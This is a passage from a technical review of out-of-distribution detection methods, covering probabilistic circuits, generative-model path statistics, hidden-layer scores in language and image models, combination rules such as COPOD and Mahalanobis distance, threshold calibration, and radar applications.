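| 1 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.542 | 0.608 |

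For single inputs, the method's OOD detection rate is no higher than its intended false-alarm rate, and the root likelihood does slightly better. With batches of ten, the method detects far more than the root likelihood does. Batches help because the detector compares averages, and a single normal input's vector usually lies far from the average. The circuit's internal nodes don't account for all of the gain, since maximum mean discrepancy, a general method for comparing two samples, detected 68% of batches of ten and 98% of batches of 100 without using them.

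Bhumika K and colleagues got the best results using only input and sum nodes. In a separate comparison, adding product nodes cut the detection rate for batches of 50 from 84% to 62%.

Larger batches bring a different problem because the threshold τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while the circuit's own errors don't shrink. The threshold is ten times smaller for 1,000 inputs than for ten, and eventually the errors exceed it even when all the data are normal. With batches of 1,000, the method falsely flagged 17.8% of normal batches of MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and 82.3% at the full 28 × 28 pixels, against a target of 5%. The circuit apparently doesn't model full-sized images well enough for the test to be useful, though it does for small ones.

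The nodes with the largest discrepancies help explain why the method flagged a batch. When 8s replaced 0s, these nodes covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 doesn't. The method currently works only with discrete variables.

### What the longer paths cost

| Detector | Work for each new input | Work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Layer comparison in a hierarchical VAE | About one pass per layer, more if averaging over many sampled codes | Training one model |
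| Signal in the Noise | Running the flow backwards, then sorting and a Fourier transform | Training one flow |
| DiffPath | 10 evaluations of the diffusion network | Path statistics for the normal data; a pretrained model can be reused |
| DISC | Denoising at every noise level, then several distance measures | Training a diffusion model and an isolation forest |
| Probabilistic circuit | One pass through the circuit, but only batches give good results | Training, plus an exact covariance calculation |

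Signal in the Noise replaces the likelihood with a detector that takes less compute. Computing the likelihood under a continuous flow requires tracking how the flow changes volume along the whole path, which took Bomatter and colleagues about six minutes per 1,000 images on one GPU. Their detector uses only the noise vector at the end of the path. Training each flow took about 20 hours.

DiffPath requires the least computation for someone who already has a suitable diffusion model. It uses ten model evaluations per image, compared with 1,000 for a diffusion likelihood and 350 to 10,000 for detectors that repeatedly corrupt and reconstruct the image. Using more steps didn't help, as the average AUROC was 0.931 with ten steps and 0.910 with 50. DiffPath loses its computational advantage if the available model is unsuitable, as Heng and colleagues expect for medical images, because the builder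 then has to include data from that field in training.

Layer comparison takes only a few passes, but the adaptive score works best with Li and colleagues' modified training, so it can't simply be added to an existing hierarchical VAE. Jaziri and colleagues acknowledge that DISC takes more computation than a standard detector and compare it to running an ensemble of models. Given DISC's results on CIFAR-10, the extra computation is hard to justify for a yes-or-no alarm. For a probabilistic circuit, the computation needed for the covariance can grow with the cube of the number of nodes, but it is needed only once.

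## Choosing layers in language models and classifiers

VAEs, flows and diffusion models learn the distribution of their inputs. Translation models, summarisers and classifiers learn to predict something from an input, so their final output isn't designed to show how unusual that input is. Their hidden layers often detect unusual inputs better, but which layers to use depends on the model, and in some comparisons the output works equally well.

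### Embedding distance against perplexity

An encoder–decoder language model reads one text with its encoder and writes another with its decoder, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its final likelihood is usually reported as perplexity. For an input x and an output of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is calculated from the likelihood of the output given the input, so it can be low even when the input is very strange. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summariser trained on BBC news that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

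Their detector uses the vectors in the last layer of the encoder or the decoder, one for each token. It averages these into a single vector z, called an embedding, and measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of the training texts, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

It then subtracts the same distance measured from a background distribution, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

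RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

For summarisation, the background is a broad collection of web pages. A text with an odd style may be far from both the training data and the background, and the subtraction removes what the two distances share. A positive result means the text is closer to general web text than to the training data. Since MD is −2 times the log-density of a Gaussian, up to a constant, RMD is a likelihood ratio like those used to correct image likelihoods, but computed on embeddings.

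Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles and tested it on five other sources. The AUROCs for the decoder's embeddings were:

| OOD texts | Perplexity | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
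| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Most of the gain over perplexity comes from plain MD, which needs only normal data. The background helps more with the encoder's embeddings, where it raises the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

With an English–French translation model, perplexity averaged 0.479 over nine OOD sets, slightly worse than guessing. The encoder's embeddings averaged 0.691 with MD and 0.843 with RMD. Every method failed on legal texts, where RMD (0.389) did worse than MD (0.511). The legal texts came from a different source, but they shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other OOD set, and the model translated them well, so a user would have had little reason to want them flagged.

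### A rerun with different results

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this experiment and identified a weakness in averaging over tokens. Suppose every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

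Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of directions from normal data, and for each direction it gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. If all weights are equal, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. On the summariser's encoder embeddings, it raised the average AUROC from 0.884 to 0.989. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal texts, the share of OOD texts missed fell from 40% to 5%. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.638.

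The result was less clear for translation. Perplexity averaged 0.723, slightly above the Mahalanobis distance on the decoder's embeddings (0.715) and not far below the new method (0.774). Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's performance here to the number of acceptable outputs. An article has many good summaries, so a summarisation model's next-word predictions can be uncertain even when the input is similar to its training data. Uncertainty is more likely to indicate an unfamiliar input in translation, because a sentence has fewer good translations.

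The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the earlier experiment, in which perplexity worked better for summarisation (0.730 on average) than for translation. The two groups trained the same kind of Transformer on the same English–French data and tested on eight of the same OOD sets. On these sets, the Mahalanobis distance on the encoder's embeddings averaged 0.69 in one experiment and 0.71 in the other, while perplexity averaged 0.46 and 0.72. On texts about information technology, perplexity scored 0.343 and 0.913. Part of the reason may be that Ren and colleagues trained for two million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. The embedding distance was much more consistent between the two models, which is a better argument for it than its margin over perplexity in either experiment.

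### What the output still adds

Users often care more about whether the output is good than whether the input is OOD. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On BBC articles, perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 with quality, while the decoder's RMD had only 0.053. When the test also included OOD texts, the correlations were 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for RMD. Adding each text's percentile ranks on the two scores gave a correlation of 0.415.

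So perplexity helps distinguish good summaries of familiar articles from bad ones, and embedding distance helps recognise unfamiliar articles. The same was true of translation, where perplexity was a better guide than embedding distance to which outputs to withhold when the system could withhold up to about 65% of them.

Perplexity also uses very little of the output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but perplexity keeps only the probability of the token it chose. If that is 0.5, the other half could belong to one close alternative or be spread over thousands of tokens. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, use the whole distribution without looking at any hidden layer. Their simpler score measures how far each step's distribution pₜ is from the uniform distribution u and averages over the output:

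a(x) = (1/T) Σₜ D_α(pₜ ‖ u),  with D_α(p ‖ u) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α uᵢ^(1−α)

D_α is the Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the KL divergence in which a small α gives more influence to unlikely tokens. A second version averages the distributions over the output and finds the most similar average among normal examples. The AUROCs were:

| OOD inputs | Likelihood | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from uniform | Distance from normal examples |
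|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closely related language | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| A different subject | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| A different kind of dialogue | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| German, for the language model BLOOMZ | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In every row, at least one of the two output scores beats the Mahalanobis distance. Much of the apparent advantage of hidden layers therefore comes from comparing them with an output reduced to a single probability per step. Similarly, a two-sided test on a VAE's ELBO achieved most of the improvement credited to the latent path.

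The likelihood did better when Darrin and colleagues measured translation quality. They set each threshold to discard about 20% of normal inputs, then calculated the remaining translations' average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Filtering by likelihood raised the average by 7.2 points, compared with 6.7 for distance from uniform and 2.2 for Mahalanobis distance. The comparison somewhat favored the likelihood, because they had fine-tuned its translation model further. Even so, filtering by Mahalanobis distance clearly did less to improve the translations users would see, despite being clearly better at finding OOD inputs.

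### Scoring every layer of a text classifier

These detectors use only the last layer of the encoder or decoder. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes an abnormality score at each layer of text classifiers such as BERT and finds that the last layer's score rarely has the highest AUROC. The best layer depends on the OOD data, so developers can't pick it in advance.

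The proposed solution is to keep all the scores. If z_ℓ is the embedding of a text at layer ℓ and D_ℓ holds the training embeddings at that layer, the text gets the vector

S(x) = (s(z₁; D₁), s(z₂; D₂), …, s(z_L; D_L))

where s can be the Mahalanobis distance, for example, or the cosine similarity to the closest training text with its sign reversed. A standard outlier detector then compares this vector with those of the training texts. For scores that depend on the class, the method does this for each class and keeps the lowest result, because a normal text only has to fit one class.

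Suppose normal texts score about (2, 6, 3) at three layers. A text that scores (6, 2, 3) has the same average and the same last-layer score, but an outlier detector given all three scores can flag it because the first two are swapped.

The experiments cover about 180 pairs of normal and OOD datasets in four languages. The average AUROCs were:

| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Plain average over layers | Isolation forest | Best detector tested |
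|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Integrated rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The depth in the last row measures how central a point is among the training points by checking many random directions. Averaging Mahalanobis distances makes detection much worse than using the last layer alone, probably because the distances have different scales and a few uninformative layers can dominate the sum. The isolation forest detects better than the last layer alone for all three scores.

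The AUROC of 0.99 comes from applying the depth measure to the vectors of cosine similarities. This combination beat an oracle that picks the best single layer for each OOD set. But it was the best of many combinations on the test data, and the same depth measure lowered the AUROC to 0.81 when applied to Mahalanobis distances. Someone building a detector without OOD data would have more reason to choose the isolation forest and expect about 0.94. Anyone who uses cosine similarity should also leave each training text out of its own comparison, because otherwise the text matches itself and gets a perfect score at every layer.

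These classifiers learned from labelled texts, so the detectors need no OOD data but aren't unsupervised in the sense used for VAEs.

### Movement between layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, measure how much an embedding changes from layer to layer. They had noticed that the last layer is a poor place to compare answers to mathematical problems, because very different questions can have the same answer. For example, "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. In their samples, about 99% of the tokens in mathematical answers were repeats, compared with about 65% in translations and summaries.

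Their trajectory volatility (TV) score averages the embeddings of the output tokens at each layer ℓ to get y_ℓ, computes the squared Mahalanobis distance f(y_ℓ) from normal data at that layer, and averages the changes:

TV(x) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ |f(y_ℓ) − f(y_{ℓ−1})|

If the distances are 10, 12, 11 and 10, the changes are 2, 1 and 1, and the TV score is about 1.3. If the distances are 10, 30, 12 and 10, the last layer's distance is still 10, but the score is about 13.3. A text with a distance of 100 at every layer would score 0 and pass as normal, so the TV score needs a distance check alongside it.

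Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Near-OOD data came from other sets of word problems, and far-OOD data from MATH, which covers subjects such as geometry and number theory. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B, far | Llama 2 7B, near | GPT-2 XL, far | GPT-2 XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
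| Input embedding distance | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Output embedding distance | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
| TV score with smoothing | 0.933 | 0.570 | 0.965 | 0.942 |

Embedding distance has no consistent advantage over perplexity here, but the TV score performs much better than both. In Llama 2, the embeddings of normal problems largely stopped changing a few layers after the 20th of 32, while those of OOD problems kept changing. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model finishing its reasoning early on familiar problems. Smoothing the path improved the result in one case and made it much worse in another, even though they reported the best of five settings.

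The paper's theorem does little to explain the result. According to the theorem, two paths are more likely to differ in volatility when they must end at the same point. But it assumes that embeddings at different layers are independent, although each Transformer layer adds to the output of the one before. Also, for continuous values, two volatilities differ with probability 1 whether or not the paths share an endpoint.

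The experiment has two other weaknesses. MultiArith has only 600 problems, 360 of them for training, while Llama 2's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from 360 points has no inverse in that many dimensions, so the distances depend on how the software works around this. Also, none of the baselines combines several layers, so we can't tell whether movement itself is informative or whether any sensible combination of the layers' distances would have worked as well.

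### Newer language models

BERT, PEGASUS and Llama 2 are all old models. Most current language models are decoder-only and learn to predict every token of a text, so they also assign a likelihood to the input. Their input perplexity is therefore much more similar to a VAE's likelihood than a translation model's output perplexity is.

There is some evidence that a language model's likelihood can help detect out-of-distribution text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, a model with public training data, is highly correlated with how often their short word sequences occur in that data. Perplexity therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of how familiar a text is. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the ratio between a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model and under the original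 pretrained model. The pretrained model serves as a ready-made background model, so the detector needs no extra training.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as OOD for a general-purpose model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data are often secret and so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them. They add that training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution is the normal one. Much recent work on hidden states therefore tries to detect wrong answers instead. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) connects the two problems by treating each next-token prediction as a classification and adapting OOD detectors for classifiers to it.

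Li, Ma and Wang (2026) make the most useful comparison for a builder in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They object that most studies test hidden states alone or against a weak output baseline, so they first combined the available output information into one strong detector. Adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones, which suggests that hidden states can perform well alone and still add very little to a strong output-based detector.

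Researchers have also continued to study movement between layers. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trains a model on the changes between successive layers and reports detecting toxic text better than classifiers trained on a single layer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that coarse summaries of a path can smooth out the differences that matter, so it compares correct and incorrect answers at each layer and generated token. The TV score is one of these coarse summaries. Both papers study the content or correctness of text rather than unfamiliar inputs. Nobody seems to have repeated the TV score's OOD test on a model from 2025 or 2026.

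### Intermediate layers in image models

Improving on the last layer is harder for images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of pretrained image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, MAE, MoCo v3, SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and supervised vision transformers. It used ImageNet as normal data and images of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures as out-of-distribution data.

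CLIP learned to match images with captions. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The detector turns these similarities into probabilities and uses the highest one as a measure of normality. At layer ℓ, with image embedding I_ℓ(x), phrase embeddings T₁ to T_K and a constant τ,

S_ℓ(x) = maxⱼ exp(cos(I_ℓ(x), Tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(I_ℓ(x), Tₖ)/τ)

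Meza De la Jara and colleagues compute this score from an intermediate layer by passing its features through the part of CLIP that normally processes only the last layer's features. They treat the other encoders similarly.

Most encoders did best at or near the last layer. A few intermediate layers did better, such as an early one in DINOv2, but the gains were small and depended on the encoder. This seems to contradict the results for text classifiers, but those detectors compare each layer with training data at that same layer. Here, every layer uses a final stage trained for the last one, which puts the early layers at a disadvantage.

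Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, improved detection consistently for CLIP's smaller encoders, moderately for MAE and MoCo v3, and hardly at all for supervised transformers. In the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, adding too many layers made detection worse. Meza De la Jara and colleagues suggest that averaging helps only when the layers carry different information but still largely agree on what the image shows. This is more true of the smaller CLIP encoders than of the others.

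They choose the layers using only unlabelled normal images:

1. List the combinations of up to five layers that include the last.
2. For each combination, compute the average score of every normal image.
3. Sort these scores into a histogram and compute its entropy, −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of images in bin b.
4. Keep the combination with the lowest entropy.

A low entropy means normal images get similar scores, which should make unusual ones easier to notice. But it doesn't ensure that OOD images get different scores. A score that was the same for every image would have the lowest possible entropy but couldn't distinguish OOD images from normal ones.

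The table shows the average share of OOD images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones:

| CLIP encoder, normal data | Last layer | Chosen layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ResNet-50x4, ImageNet | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC | 40.2% | 27.0% |
| ViT-B/32, Pascal VOC | 44.8% | 43.8% |

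Results on individual datasets varied considerably around the averages. With ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, the miss rate fell from 57% to 26% on textures but rose from 37% to 46% on scenes from the SUN dataset. On two near-OOD sets, the average AUROC improved from 0.681 to 0.757, but the detector still missed three quarters of the images.

Choosing layers at random gave similar results on average but varied much more, so most of the benefit seems to come from using several layers, and the entropy rule mainly protects against an unlucky choice. Choosing layers by entropy takes under a minute on one GPU, and the extra layers add little to the running time. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that the useful depth differs between the image and text encoders, then develops the entropy rule further.

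### Why the results don't transfer directly to VAEs

A path statistic for a VAE has a stronger baseline to beat than a classifier's confidence or a translator's perplexity. The VAE's ELBO at least approximates the density of the input, whereas a classifier's training doesn't penalise high confidence on unfamiliar images. The ELBO's failures can also be partly corrected without using the path.

The hidden layers also differ because CLIP and the language models were pretrained on huge, varied collections that probably included material like the "OOD" data, and their training rewarded telling subjects apart. Training a VAE only on clothing doesn't push it to represent a digit distinctively. The VAE also has no equivalent of CLIP's final stage, which can turn any layer into a score. The closest substitute is RaPP's comparison of hidden layers, which on MNIST worked best near the input, the reverse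 of the pattern in most of these image encoders. A builder should therefore test the VAE's own layers rather than borrow a preferred depth from a classifier.

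## Combining the statistics and setting a threshold

A detector that records several path statistics combines them into a single score for each input, then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the input is out-of-distribution. The main combination rules differ in whether high values, low values or both count as suspicious, and in what they assume about correlation between the statistics.

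### Four combination rules

A detector can combine path statistics into one score using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which language-model detectors also apply to embeddings. For a vector t of statistics, it is (t − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − m), where m and Σ are the mean and covariance on normal data. This score flags departures in any direction and accounts for linear correlation. Suppose two statistics have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The squared distance is 2.3 for the values (1.5, 1.5) but 90 for (1.5, −1.5), because the two statistics almost never differ by that much. The score works best when normal data form a single elliptical cloud. If they form two equal clusters, a point in the empty space halfway between them scores zero.

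LPath mainly uses COPOD, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, designed as a general outlier detector with nothing to tune. For each statistic j, let Fⱼ(t) be the share of training values at or below t, and Gⱼ(t) the share at or above it. COPOD computes two sums,

left = −Σⱼ log Fⱼ(tⱼ)  and  right = −Σⱼ log Gⱼ(tⱼ)

and a third that uses, for each statistic, whichever tail is longer in the training data (judged by its skewness). The score is the largest of the three.

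COPOD is named after copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on one another, but it multiplies one-variable probabilities, which is only correct if the statistics are independent. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly for a later detector with the same scoring formula. In the example above, COPOD gives (1.5, 1.5) a score of 5.4 and gives the far stranger (1.5, −1.5) the same score or a lower one, depending on the skewness.

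The choice of tail is also less reliable than COPOD's benchmark results suggest. On 30 datasets, choosing tails by skewness gave an average AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.782 for using both tails equally. But the training data in these benchmarks included outliers, up to 46% of a dataset, which helped to lengthen the tail. When the training data contain no outliers, the longer tail may not be on the side where OOD inputs will fall. COPOD can also miss outliers that aren't in the tail of any single variable. On one such dataset, of radar signals from the ionosphere, ECOD reached 0.831 and a nearest-neighbour detector 0.927.

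DoSE estimates a smooth density q̂ⱼ for each statistic and adds up the negative logarithms:

score(t) = −Σⱼ log q̂ⱼ(tⱼ),  with q̂ⱼ(t) = (1/nhⱼ) Σᵢ φ((t − tᵢⱼ)/hⱼ)

Here tᵢⱼ is the value of statistic j for training input i, φ is the standard Gaussian density and hⱼ sets the amount of smoothing. This rule works without specifying whether high or low values are anomalous, and it can even flag a value in a gap between two clusters. But it assumes the statistics are independent, which is false for the Glow version of DoSE, where one of the three statistics is the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues therefore also tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around all the statistics jointly. This raised the CelebA model's AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.861 to 0.949, but lowered the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC against SVHN from 0.973 to 0.955.

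Signal in the Noise scores an input by its highest quantile among held-out normal images:

S(t) = maxⱼ Fⱼ(tⱼ)

One very unusual statistic is enough to flag an input, but an input that is slightly unusual in every statistic can pass. The rule also works only if high values are the suspicious ones. This is true of the two noise tests in Signal in the Noise, but not of DoSE's statistics or LPath's code length. Replacing each quantile F with |2F − 1|, which is close to 1 at both ends, could handle these cases, but it would lose some sensitivity if OOD inputs fall on only one side. Every value above the calibration maximum gets a quantile of 1, so the most extreme inputs can't be ranked. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, 18 images tied for the top score.

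### Preparing the statistics

Huang and colleagues found that LPath's reconstruction error and code length had extremely skewed distributions. They replace each value t with z = Φ⁻¹(F(t)), where F(t) is the value's quantile and Φ⁻¹ converts that quantile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. For example, a value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. They then apply a linear transformation that removes the correlations between the statistics.

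The quantile transform helps Mahalanobis distance by making the data closer to Gaussian, but it preserves the order of the values, so it leaves COPOD's left and right sums unchanged. Decorrelation brings the data closer to COPOD's independence assumption but doesn't change Mahalanobis distance, which already corrects for correlation. The quantile transform also has a drawback for COPOD, because it removes the skewness that COPOD uses to choose a tail and leaves the choice dependent on whatever skewness decorrelation reintroduces.

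Neither step guarantees independence. If z is a standard Gaussian, z and z² are uncorrelated, though the first determines the second.

Huang and colleagues' argument for using few statistics is strongest when we estimate a joint density. If we divide each of three statistics into ten intervals, we get 1,000 cells, and 50,000 training images average 50 per cell. With six statistics there are a million cells, nearly all empty. COPOD and DoSE avoid this problem by treating each statistic separately. Mahalanobis distance is a compromise, since it requires estimating six variances and covariances for three statistics and 500,500 for a thousand.

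Adding more statistics has a drawback even when each has its own accurate distribution. Uninformative statistics add noise to a sum and raise the threshold on a maximum. With 100 independent statistics and a 5% false positive rate, a detector that uses the maximum flags an input only if at least one statistic is beyond its 99.95th percentile.

### One input under each rule

Suppose an input has quantiles of 0.60, 0.997 and 0.55 on three independent statistics, where high values are suspicious. Their average is 0.716, which looks ordinary. We could instead flag an input when its maximum quantile exceeds a threshold t. For a normal input, all three quantiles are below t with probability t³, so a 5% false positive rate requires t³ = 0.95, or t ≈ 0.983. This input's maximum is 0.997, so this rule flags it.

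The table compares the first input with a second, whose quantiles are all 0.95. For Mahalanobis distance and the density sum, the quantiles are first converted to Gaussian values. For the first input, these values are 0.25, 2.75 and 0.13, and their squares sum to 7.63. All the thresholds give 5% false positives. The COPOD threshold assumes that all three statistics have their longer tail on the right.

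| Rule | Threshold | (0.60, 0.997, 0.55) | (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum quantile | 0.983 | 0.997, flagged | 0.950, passes |
| COPOD | 7.2 | 7.5, flagged | 9.0, flagged |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 7.81 | 7.63, passes | 8.12, flagged |
| Density sum | 6.66 | 6.57, passes | 6.82, flagged |

If the preparation works perfectly, the statistics are independent and Gaussian. The density sum is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the last two rules always agree.

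### How the rules compare in practice

Huang and colleagues ran LPath with both COPOD and Mahalanobis distance. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, both reached an AUROC of 0.99 against SVHN, while against CIFAR-100 COPOD reached 0.62 and Mahalanobis distance 0.58. Over all 13 pairs of datasets, COPOD did better on nine, worse on two and the same on two, with an average of 0.76 compared with 0.74. Mahalanobis distance had its largest lead on mirrored MNIST digits (0.75 to 0.65), and COPOD had its largest on digits flipped top to bottom (0.87 to 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the statistics matter more than the rule for combining them. That seems right on average, though the digit results show that the rule can still matter for particular kinds of OOD data. These results, like LPath's others, are the best of several, so small differences mean little.

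Bomatter and colleagues compared the maximum quantile with DoSE's density sum, using the same two noise statistics for both. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum quantile scored 0.946 against SVHN and the density sum scored 0.915. Against CelebA, they scored 0.671 and 0.615. Fitting either rule on training images instead of held-out ones changed its scores by at most 0.002.

Part of this advantage probably comes from knowing that high values are the ones to flag. The maximum flags only those, whereas the density sum also gives high scores to rare low values, such as those from noise that looks unusually close to Gaussian. A fairer comparison would sum the logarithms of the upper-tail probabilities, as COPOD's right sum does.

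### Setting the threshold when statistics are dependent

The threshold of 0.983 assumes that the three statistics are independent, but path statistics come from the same network and are often correlated. If the three were exact copies, this threshold would flag only 1.7% of normal inputs, and the detector would miss OOD inputs that a lower threshold could catch while still flagging only 5% of normal inputs. Dependence can't raise the rate above 5.1%, because each of the three statistics exceeds 0.983 on only 1.7% of normal inputs.

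Summing the statistics causes more false alarms when they are correlated. If three statistics were identical, the COPOD threshold of 7.2 would flag about 18% of normal inputs, because one mildly unusual value would count three times.

Calibration on held-out normal data solves the problem for every rule. Bomatter and colleagues use half of their calibration set to convert the statistics to quantiles and the other half to find how the combined score is distributed. For their own two statistics, this gave nearly the same result as the independence formula. When they combined two tests that both look for non-Gaussian values, the formula was far too conservative, but calibration still gave the intended false positive rate.

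### What the guarantee covers

Flagging any image that scores higher than the 50th-highest of 999 held-out normal images gives a false positive rate of 5%. A new normal image from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. This is true for any combination rule, however strongly the statistics depend on one another. A poor VAE makes the detector miss more OOD inputs but doesn't change the false positive rate.

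The images used to set the threshold must not come from the training set. A VAE usually reconstructs its training images slightly better than new ones, so a threshold based on training reconstruction errors would be too low and flag too many normal inputs. AUROC wouldn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a somewhat higher or lower rate. Bomatter and colleagues prove a bound for one set of n images, divided equally. With two statistics, the false positive rate is at most

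α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where α is the intended rate. For 5,000 images, an intended rate of 5% and 95% confidence, this limits the true rate only to 19.6%. Most of the margin comes from the middle term, which covers errors in the individual quantiles. That term is unnecessary for controlling false positives, because the second half calibrates the score exactly as the detector computes it, errors included. Without it, the limit is 7.7%.

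The false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal inputs, so some kinds of normal image may trigger far more false alarms than others, as images with large plain backgrounds do in Signal in the Noise. The guarantee doesn't cover how many OOD inputs the detector catches, which depends on OOD data that the builder doesn't have.

The guarantee fails when normal data drift, because new inputs then come from a different distribution than the calibration images. Suppose the scores are roughly Gaussian and a new camera raises them all by one standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false positives would then flag 26% of normal images. If the camera lowered the scores by the same amount, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.4%, and the detector would probably miss more OOD inputs without anyone noticing. The builder can recalibrate on recent data, but someone has to check that the data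 are normal, since OOD inputs among them could raise the threshold.

### When OOD inputs are rare

Even a well-calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

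For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. That rate is hard to calibrate because only two or three of 2,500 held-out images would exceed the threshold. It is also hard to achieve, since even a detector with a high AUROC may catch few OOD inputs at such a strict threshold. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. A hospital couldn't ask a doctor to review 54 recordings for every one that is really unusual, but 5% might be acceptable if an alarm only switches the system to a slower backup.

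### Two applications from 2026

Radar operators normally choose the false alarm rate first. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on radar echoes from the sea without any targets, so that a boat would be OOD. The network uses complex numbers, which preserve the signal's phase and therefore information about a target's speed. Its score is the squared reconstruction error, and they set the threshold on separate target-free data for a 1% false alarm rate.

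They also combined the VAE with a classical radar detector. Each score becomes a p-value, the share of target-free scores above it, and the combined score is

S = −(w log p_classical + (1 − w) log p_VAE)

where the weight w can differ for each of 16 target speeds. This is COPOD's right sum with weights. Because the two detectors may be dependent, Rouzoumka and colleagues set a new threshold for the combined score, again using target-free data.

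On two recordings from the South African coast, the VAE's usefulness depended on how the signals were prepared. On raw signals, it did poorly for targets with no speed towards or away from the radar, which are the hardest to distinguish from waves. On one recording, one version of the combination was slightly worse than the classical detector alone. After each signal was decorrelated using echoes from neighbouring distances, the combination could detect about 80% of targets on the other recording with signals 1 to 2 decibels weaker (21% to 37% less power) than the classical detector needed. Calibration that adapts to slowly changing seas was left to future work.

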